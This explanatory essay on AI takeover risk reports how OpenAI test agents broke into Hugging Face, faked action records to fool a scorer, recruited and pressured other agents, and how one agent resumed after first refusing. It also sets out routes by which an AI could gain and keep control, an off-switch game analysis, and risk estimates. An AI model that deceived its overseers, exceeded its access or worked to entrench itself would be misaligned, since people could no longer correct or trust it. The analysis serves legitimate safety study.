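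Several things the agents did match the list of instrumental goals. They collected passwords and access that could serve many purposes. Some stopped their own tasks and looked for ways to make the whole group more capable. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries, all of which METR described as small-scale.

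The agents sought access to computers to get a passing score, not to gain lasting control over people. In the cases METR saw, when the agents reasoned about faking records, they always aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not humans. On 12 July a large share of the runs ended, including those of all the coordinators METR had identified, and the attack lost most of its momentum. A group trying to stay in power would presumably have planned how to continue after those runs ended.

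That conclusion depends on whether METR identified the motive correctly. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not run the main model themselves. The investigation did not cover whether the agents it studied would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

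Some agents refused to take part and called the attack clearly unethical. One recognised that it should not harm an outside company and stopped, but resumed after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

### Competing explanations

Some of this looks like role-play. The agents described themselves as a "swarm" and a "collective", and those recruiting for risky experiments pressured others in ways familiar from human organisations. Human writing is full of conspiracies and loyal comrades, so a model could easily adopt such a role. But role-play doesn't explain days of patient technical work well. It is also not very reassuring, because an agent with real tools can do real harm while playing a role.

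The incident also weakens the claim that bad behaviour is just an artefact of artificial tests. The test was artificial, with impossible tasks and missing safeguards, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than 100-fold, which fits the view that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its circumstances. But developers will keep running tests without safeguards because they need to know what their models can do.

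Ordinary reward-seeking is the best explanation of why the attack began. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* similarly describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. Reward-seeking seems not to explain why some agents risked their own tasks to help others, because an agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. However, many of these agents had already seen an answer they expected to disqualify them, and the recruiters told them they had nothing to lose. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents legitimately worked together. The agents may have been following habits that had earned reward, as Turner's account of trained systems would suggest, rather than calculating how to earn more.

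Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. But she concedes that these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or pursuing a long-term plan.

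Her "50%" is an impression, since no scale exists for measuring the distance between cheating in a test and ruling the world. To take control, an agent would need to keep pursuing a goal after its task had ended, and nothing in the incident shows agents doing that. But her reading is compatible with OpenAI's. The agents sought access, allies and concealment to pass a test, which is how the takeover argument predicts a system with an ordinary task would behave. The argument still lacks evidence of goals open-ended enough to make lasting control worthwhile.

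The International AI Safety Report 2026, the most authoritative general assessment, was written by a large group of independent experts and published in February, before the incident. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. This judgement did not cover what the systems would try to do. The report also noted that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use.

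OpenAI's agents then found previously unknown security flaws in several systems and used them together, which the company called a "warning shot". It said its models were becoming capable enough that they could allow "real loss of control". The report's main conclusion still holds for takeover, because OpenAI detected the agents and began shutting them down. But according to OpenAI's timeline, that happened more than a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company found them through an alert about unusual activity on its own systems.

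## How a more capable system could gain and keep control

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because it still controlled the computers they ran on and did not depend on the agents for anything important. To take control of human affairs, a system would have to overcome both obstacles. It would need to gain influence over people, machines and money, and then reach a position from which people could not remove it.

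### Routes from capability to control

An AI system can act through anyone who believes what it writes, follows its advice or accepts its money, and those people don't have to know what they are contributing to. This is why Hinton emphasizes manipulation so much.

A system could gain control more directly through access to computers, because software runs bank accounts, factories and power grids. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained this kind of access, though they were far from controlling anything a society relies on.

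Copying lets a system work on many things at once, and deleting one copy leaves the others running. But each copy of a leading model needs expensive chips, so a hidden copy would have to run in somebody's data centre, where the owner might notice the computing load or the bill.

An AI system that does useful work can also earn money, which buys computing power and human labour without any need for deception.

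Being good at a job is the route to control that requires the least cunning. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push companies into giving AI systems authority over investments, suppliers and hiring. Suppose two wholesalers use the same AI system to order stock. One has a manager check every order, which takes a day, while the other lets the system order at once. If the orders are usually right, the first wholesaler pays for the checks and gets its goods later. It will be tempted to drop the checks even if nobody there fully trusts the system.

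These routes can reinforce each other. A system could use money to buy chips, run more copies of itself on them, and have the copies earn more money. A record of good decisions will also make it easier for the system to persuade people to trust it with bigger ones. Nobody knows how far this could go, but researchers have measured persuasion in some detail.

### The evidence on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The UK government's AI Security Institute supported the research. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether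 their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in each expert group could win up to £1,000. They included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it.

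| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, though possibly by chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

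The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, and it then tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Its advantage therefore seems to come from speed and volume. These experiments do not show the gap in understanding that Hinton's comparison with an adult and a two-year-old suggests.

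The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A system that deceived people would therefore have had no disadvantage in this setting.

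In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about the charity were no longer detectably more generous after four and a half months.

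A 13-point shift in one conversation is large, but it falls far short of controlling someone. The participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers and had little to lose by changing their minds. An engineer has much more reason to be careful when an AI system asks for a password. But a takeover would not require lasting changes of opinion. One person's decision at the right moment might be enough, and a system that can talk to a million people at once has a good chance of finding someone who will make it. The researchers also mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets, and these auditors may have to read a lot of AI-written text.

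### A sudden takeover

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. In his main scenario, a system behaves well while it is weak, because open defiance would get it shut down. It prepares in secret, and by the time it acts openly, nobody can stop it.

This is much more plausible if an intelligence explosion happens. If two developers follow the fastest path in the earlier table six months apart, the leader's system is about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's after 20 months, and more than 30 times as capable after 39 months. If capability instead doubled every 12 months, the ratio would stay at about 1.4, and the follower would always be close enough to notice what the leader was doing and respond.

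A sudden takeover also requires a system that seeks power and hides it until it is ready. Many people who doubt the takeover argument have this scenario in mind, which requires the most demanding version of all four steps to be true.

### Losing control gradually

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without a jump in AI capability or a plot by AI systems. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of deliberate action, such as voting, strikes and boycotts, but more because these institutions can't function without people. About 60 per cent of American economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

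If AI systems did most of this work better and more cheaply, people would be needed less and would have less power to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes and so have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for its police and army would depend on its citizens even less. It would also be free of a restraint that affects even dictators, the possibility that human soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

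Culture could change in a similar way. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems wrote and passed on much of what people read, such a belief could keep spreading without human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI companies and share out the money would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They also expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion.

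People might have little say in what the economy produces but still be richer than ever, at least for a while. In a worse outcome, AI companies and AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could no longer afford necessities.

This version of the takeover argument does not depend on the second of the four steps, because no AI system has to seek power. Each one can do exactly what its owner asks, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent a takeover. If AI systems ended up making the important decisions, that would still be a takeover in the sense used here, because people would have agreed to each transfer of authority without meaning to give up so much in total.

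The comparison with oil states gives the argument some support but does not prove it. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. Other countries with strong institutions might keep control of AI wealth in the same way. But oil never replaced Norway's officials, judges and soldiers, so Norway tests only part of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while it still needed people for much of the work, people would keep much of their leverage.

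*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanent decline. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe includes this idea of a single decisive moment. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks, that gradually weaken institutions until a further shock causes their irreversible collapse.

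Accumulative risk differs from gradual disempowerment in how it ends. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the economy keeps running and may even boom, but people no longer direct it. In an accumulative collapse, institutions fail, and there may be nobody in charge, human or machine. That would be an existential catastrophe but not a takeover. The idea is also hard to test in advance, because Kasirzadeh leaves open how much damage a society could absorb before reaching the critical point.

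### The off-switch game

If Omohundro is right about basic drives, a system with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off. That would make it harder to rely on the off switch, which is the safeguard many people think of first. Turing considered it in a 1951 radio talk, when he imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design that would remove this reason. They imagined a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

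Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Its options then have these average values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

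The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, even without a rule requiring it to obey, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This equals 2 when *e* is 0.4. If the human is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by acting without permission.

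The threshold of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action because the possible gain and loss are equal. In such cases, a robot that favours acting will wait only if the human makes fewer mistakes than it does. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will wait only for a human who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. This is a serious problem for using the design to control a superintelligence, which would presumably be right more often than its supervisors about most things.

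A robot should sometimes ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot is dangerous because it will bypass people in just the cases where they could have corrected it. Making every robot very unsure is not a good solution either, since a robot that doubts everything is not much use. The researchers found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

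Their main calculations assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any pattern of beliefs and errors and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The game's most important limitation as a model of takeover is its assumption that the robot's goal is to serve the human. If training had given a system some other goal, it would learn nothing useful from the human's decision and would have no reason to wait for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn more about what people want, and then decide for itself.

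In the game, the human also understands the proposed action, and the robot does exactly what it proposed. But a person who had to judge thousands of pages of code might do no better than chance. In that case, *e* would be 0.5 and waiting would be worth only 1, so the robot would act without waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies versions in which the players can't see everything.

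### Why people might not regain control

Switching the robot off has a payoff of 0 in the game, but it could do great harm in a society that relied on AI systems. Suppose hospitals, payments and food deliveries all ran on the same system, and shutting it down had a payoff of −12 instead. A human who never makes mistakes would then allow even the bad action, although the switch still worked, because −10 is better than −12. This is what Hinton meant by people being completely dependent on the machine.

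Dependence on AI can grow even if nobody plans it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. A country that had stopped training accountants or air traffic controllers could not go back to using people within a month. A country that switched off its AI systems while its rivals kept theirs running might also fall behind economically and militarily, so each country might wait for the others to go first.

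Sudden and gradual takeovers would be hard to reverse for different reasons. After a sudden one, a system that seeks power would defend its position, for example by keeping copies of itself in many places and persuading or paying people to protect them. After a gradual one, people would have lost the leverage that strikes, taxes and skills once gave them, so regaining control would be hard even if the machines did not resist.

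Neither kind of loss has to be permanent. Countries have given up things they depended on, such as leaded petrol, though this took decades and required a substitute. A society that kept enough trained people and manual backups could switch off its AI systems much more easily. But it would have to pay for them even while the AI worked well, and competition would push it to cut that spending.

### Whether intelligence brings power

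Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, dispute the argument's assumption so far that a more capable system could turn its abilities into influence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world as tools that people adopted over many years. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Where mistakes are dangerous, they say, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators move slowly.

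They also argue that human power has come from tools rather than raw intelligence. People today are far more powerful than their Stone Age ancestors, who had similar brains. If so, Bostrom's comparison between humans and other animals is less worrying than it looks, because AI is itself a tool that would make people more powerful. But an AI agent is less like a tool, because it can choose and use other tools by itself.

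*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later companion essay, describes a long series of steps between a gain in capability and its effect on society, with a chance for people to intervene at each one. This is a good reply to the idea that a brilliant system in a data centre would soon rule the world, but it is incomplete, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had adopted them.

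Slow adoption is also compatible with a gradual takeover. *AI is not normal technology*, a response to the original essay, accepts that AI spreads slowly and is less reliable than test scores imply, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate its effects. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of an executive such as Tim Cook of Apple. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines did that work too. If "normal" technology includes machines that make most business decisions, the normal-technology view differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues mainly on timing and whether people will choose to stop.

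Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers in Montreal and at Google, wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* for the magazine Noema after a group of experts called AI an extinction risk in May 2023. They argue that AI faces physical limits because it can't maintain itself. People mine the metals, run the power stations, build the chips and lay the cables, so a superintelligence would need people as much as people need plants for oxygen. It would have a reason to keep them alive until machines had taken over the whole supply chain. They add that robotics is progressing much more slowly than software, and that people could intervene at each major step towards full automation.

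This is a strong argument against early extinction, but a weaker one against a takeover. Farmers depend on their cattle and still control them. A system that needed human workers would have reason to keep them alive and to make sure they kept working. The checkpoints would help only if people recognised them and agreed to stop there. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they would, since each step towards automation would be profitable for whoever took it first.

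Richards and colleagues consider the reply that an AI system could manipulate people into doing the physical work. They propose training people and building software to resist manipulation, as companies already do against fraudulent emails. The later persuasion experiments make this look harder, because participants were very poor at spotting false claims. But those participants had no training or software to help them, so the experiments do not show that such defences would fail.

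A 2025 RAND Corporation report considered three ways AI might cause human extinction: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report concluded that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present. AI could still cause great destruction if somebody programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist says many AI researchers see extinction as plausible, but that it would not be easy to bring about.

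Killing everyone is much harder than controlling most people, so the RAND result is weak evidence about a takeover that leaves people alive. Companies and governments may also create two of the conditions it lists for ordinary commercial reasons, by giving AI access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. The result is more useful as a guide to prevention, because it suggests keeping AI away from a fairly short list of dangerous systems.

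People would also have AI to help defend them. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues that an AI system that could design a deadly virus could also help develop a vaccine quickly. In computer security, AI can also find flaws so that people can fix them before an attacker uses them. Such defenses would make a sudden takeover much harder if many systems of similar strength existed and most of them did what people asked. They would help less if the defending systems shared the attacker's faults, as copies of one model would, or if they could be persuaded to join in, as some of OpenAI's agents were.

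## Estimates of how likely a takeover is

Researchers still disagree about what goals AI systems will have, how much people will depend on them and how well defences will work. Any single figure for the risk of a takeover therefore combines many uncertain judgments. Most people who give a figure reach it by intuition. Carlsmith (2021), who was then working on existential risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk step by step and published the arithmetic in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

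### Carlsmith's six premises

Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. All of them concern the years up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
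| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

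Carlsmith therefore put the probability of a takeover at about 5.4 per cent and that of an existential catastrophe at about 5.1 per cent. The second figure is lower because he allowed a small chance that AI systems would create a good future after taking control. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell which of his views had changed.

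He gave alignment problems only a 40 per cent chance of being so severe, partly because he expected tests to expose many dangerous systems before release. Companies would also have reason to fear lawsuits and regulation. He expected smaller failures to serve as warnings before one cost a trillion dollars. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but even a failure of that size would fall far short of ending human control.

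Changing one or two premises can move the result a long way.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 5% |
| Feasible systems and strong incentives both at 95% | 9% |
| Much harder alignment at 80% instead of 40% | 10% |
| All of the changes above | 18% |
| Much harder alignment at 10% | 1.3% |
| Much harder alignment and disempowerment both at 10% | 0.3% |

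The premises about feasibility and incentives look much more likely to be true in 2026 than in 2021, since companies now compete to sell AI agents. But even treating both as nearly certain raises the overall estimate only to 9 per cent. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether developers can build capable systems that don't seek power, and whether people could contain the ones that do. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

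### Whether multiplying the steps misleads

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each is estimated assuming that the earlier premises are true. People find it hard to imagine those premises being true, and they may treat the steps as more independent than they are.

Multiplying the separate chances of each step towards a takeover can give too low an estimate if the steps tend to happen together. For example, if alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening if it is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy, then each step has a 50 per cent chance overall. Multiplying those three chances gives 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5 per cent, which is almost three times as high. Someone who saw the first step happen should suspect that alignment is hard, and should raise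 the chance of the next step from 50 to 82 per cent.

People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower overall probability. Six premises at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent, while twelve give 28 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith checked for it by cutting his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. These also multiply to about 5 per cent, but he admitted that he had got used to thinking with the original six, so this was a weak check.

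A takeover could also happen if one of the premises is false. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore called his total a lower bound and thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He left out catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking by AI systems, so the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would mostly be an additional risk.

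An argument with too few premises can make an estimate too high, because one premise may hide several conditions. Permanent disempowerment requires that the systems resist correction, that rival AI systems don't stop them and that people never regain control. If Carlsmith had overlooked a condition with an even chance of being met, the true figure would be half of his. He also had a more general doubt, because his scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go" and he thought that such visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were also already worried about AI. The arithmetic can't show whether these doubts outweigh the reasons for thinking his figure is too low.

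### What the surveys asked

Surveying many people should reduce the influence of any one person's mood or friends. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

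The median matches Carlsmith's original estimate, but the two figures cover different events. The survey question had no deadline, and it would also include extinction caused by people using AI as a weapon.

About 20,000 researchers received invitations, and roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them adopt an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some ask people to assume that machines will outperform humans. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it invited every author it could reach from leading publications, hid the topic in its invitation and paid people to respond. Hiding the topic should have kept worried researchers from being more likely to open the survey, but people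 like Dietterich could still leave once they saw the questions.

Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked and how the question is worded. When researchers asked a similar question of the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer before the event was about 50 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that different descriptions of human-level AI moved experts' median date for its arrival by more than 69 years.

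In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. They did not ask for probabilities because they think doing so hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. Of the 3,718 who answered the question, 3.4 per cent named existential risk, compared with 10.6 per cent for malicious use and 8.8 per cent for misinformation. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, and 1 per cent named disempowerment. Worries related to a takeover therefore came to about 8 per cent at most.

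This is good evidence that most AI researchers don't see takeover as their main worry. But it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey. A researcher could give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The response rate was also only 7.6 per cent, and the survey took place two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

In May and June 2026, also before the attack, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a more precise event. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The panel includes AI experts and top forecasters, known as *superforecasters*. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for slow and rapid AI progress. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article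 gives both groups' medians without assuming either pace.

| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, while in the slow scenario it remains a capable assistant.

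These are not estimates of takeover either, since they would include a nuclear war that AI helped to start, if it killed enough people, and exclude a takeover that left everyone alive. The experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who run the panel, found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

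Estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025, and gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But the University of Queensland (2026) explains that "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, a global collapse of democracy or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion by Carlsmith's figures. A headline about a 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe could therefore refer to an event that humanity would recover from within a few years.

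### Individual estimates

People who give a personal figure, often called *p(doom)*, rarely define the event as carefully as the surveys do. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports this figure and Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, which has no time limit. Amodei's 2025 figure of 25 per cent was for things going "really, really badly", which could include a takeover, a dictatorship or a terrible war.

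Hubinger's estimate is much higher than the panel's. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Hubinger gave at least a 10 per cent chance that it would kill everyone in less than half that time. He knows Anthropic's models better than most of the panel could, but people who choose to work on AI safety are probably more worried about it to begin with.

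The magazine New Humanist reports that LeCun thinks doom is less likely than an asteroid strike, which puts it well below 1 per cent. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99 per cent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, so comparing two people's figures may not show whether they agree about the future.

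Yudkowsky and Soares's book, subtitled "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*), makes a conditional claim that leaves open how likely anyone is to build such a system. A comparison with Carlsmith therefore has to leave out his premises about feasibility and incentives. The probabilities he gives the other four multiply to about 10 per cent, so he and they still disagree greatly about what would happen once such a system was built. Part of the gap comes from the systems they have in mind, since Carlsmith's need to beat people only at some important tasks.

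Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, distinguishes the risk of takeover from the risk of mass death. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and he says that most people "could" then die. A single probability of doom would hide that he expects the loss of control but describes the deaths only as possible.

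Ball (2026) argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. Hubinger gave his figure when his employer was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and some people took it for marketing. A commercial motive is a good reason to ask how someone arrived at an estimate, but it can't explain why Hinton, who had left Google, gave a similar one.

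### Testing the estimates

Hinton has said that anyone who estimates the probability of an AI takeover is "really just making a wild guess". People can normally check forecasters by seeing whether events the forecasters call 10 per cent likely happen about one time in ten. Nobody can do this for takeovers, because none has happened and there might only ever be one.

If no catastrophe happened by 2070, that would do little to show which estimate was better. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance, and someone who put it at 10 per cent gave it a 90 per cent chance, so the evidence would favour the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1.

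Carlsmith published his figures anyway because he thought readers would learn even less from a phrase such as "significant risk". With his numbers, a critic can identify the premise they reject and work out how much the total should change, which isn't possible with a single p(doom) figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute can score its panel's predictions of near-term events, but skill at those may not carry over to something without precedent. Its experts put the risk by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI progress is rapid, five times their figure for slow progress. They appear to have underestimated AI progress, so correcting for this should raise their overall estimate above 5 per cent, but probably not above 10 per cent.

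## Reasons for treating takeover as a separate subject

Researchers can count how often a chatbot invents a fact, but they have no past takeovers against which to check a forecast of one. Hinton also separates the risks by timing and cause in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He says the short-term risks, including job losses, fake election videos, cyberattacks, engineered viruses and biased decisions, come mainly from people misusing AI while "people are still in charge". He describes the longer-term problem as AI "taking over".

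The mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mostly on AI safety, sees a less sharp division between the fields. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he calls the difference "mostly one of emphasis". A difference of emphasis may justify separate conferences, but a deeper separation would require takeover to have some feature that the other harms lack.

### Who acts and how capable the system is

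Hinton separates takeover from misuse mainly by who is acting. When someone uses AI to deceive voters, the police can look for that person. In a takeover, the system itself would act against people's wishes.

Some of Hinton's examples don't fit this division. If a parole board relies on a biased tool, the officials may sincerely believe it makes their decisions fairer, so nobody is misusing anything. In *Banquet speech*, given a few days after the interview, Hinton (2024) listed weapons that "decide by themselves who to kill or maim" among the short-term risks. A person sends such a weapon, but the machine picks the victim. People could also bring about a takeover themselves by handing over one decision after another, as in the gradual version that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

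Capability seems a better reason to separate takeover from the harms of chatbots, which don't require superhuman ability, but it doesn't separate takeover from misuse, which also gets more dangerous as AI improves. Hinton expects that designing viruses will soon be relatively easy, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". An AI that helped this person would need to be very good at biology, but it wouldn't need goals of its own. A gradual takeover might need only systems that are cheaper than human staff and slightly better at the work. Capability is therefore a good reason to study engineered viruses and takeover together, although Hinton separates them.

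Hinton's labels also refer to time. Häggström wants people to stop calling the two sets of problems "near-term" and "long-term" because forecasts have changed so much. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a well-known forecast that transformative AI was about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates were below ten years. Hinton guessed in Stockholm that there was a 50 per cent chance of AI becoming smarter than people in four to 19 years, possibly as early as 2028. If takeover were a separate subject only because it was far off, it would stop being one when forecasts got shorter.

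### What people can measure

Hinton worries less about bias than many people do, because he thinks it is easier to measure in a machine than in a person. If parole officials released white prisoners and refused black ones, a model trained on their decisions would do the same. But a developer can freeze the model's *weights*, the numbers that store the strengths of its connections, and measure its bias on as many test cases as they like. People change their behaviour when they realise that someone is measuring their prejudice, which Hinton calls the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. He thinks the aim should be AI that is much less biased than the system it replaces, even if some bias remains.

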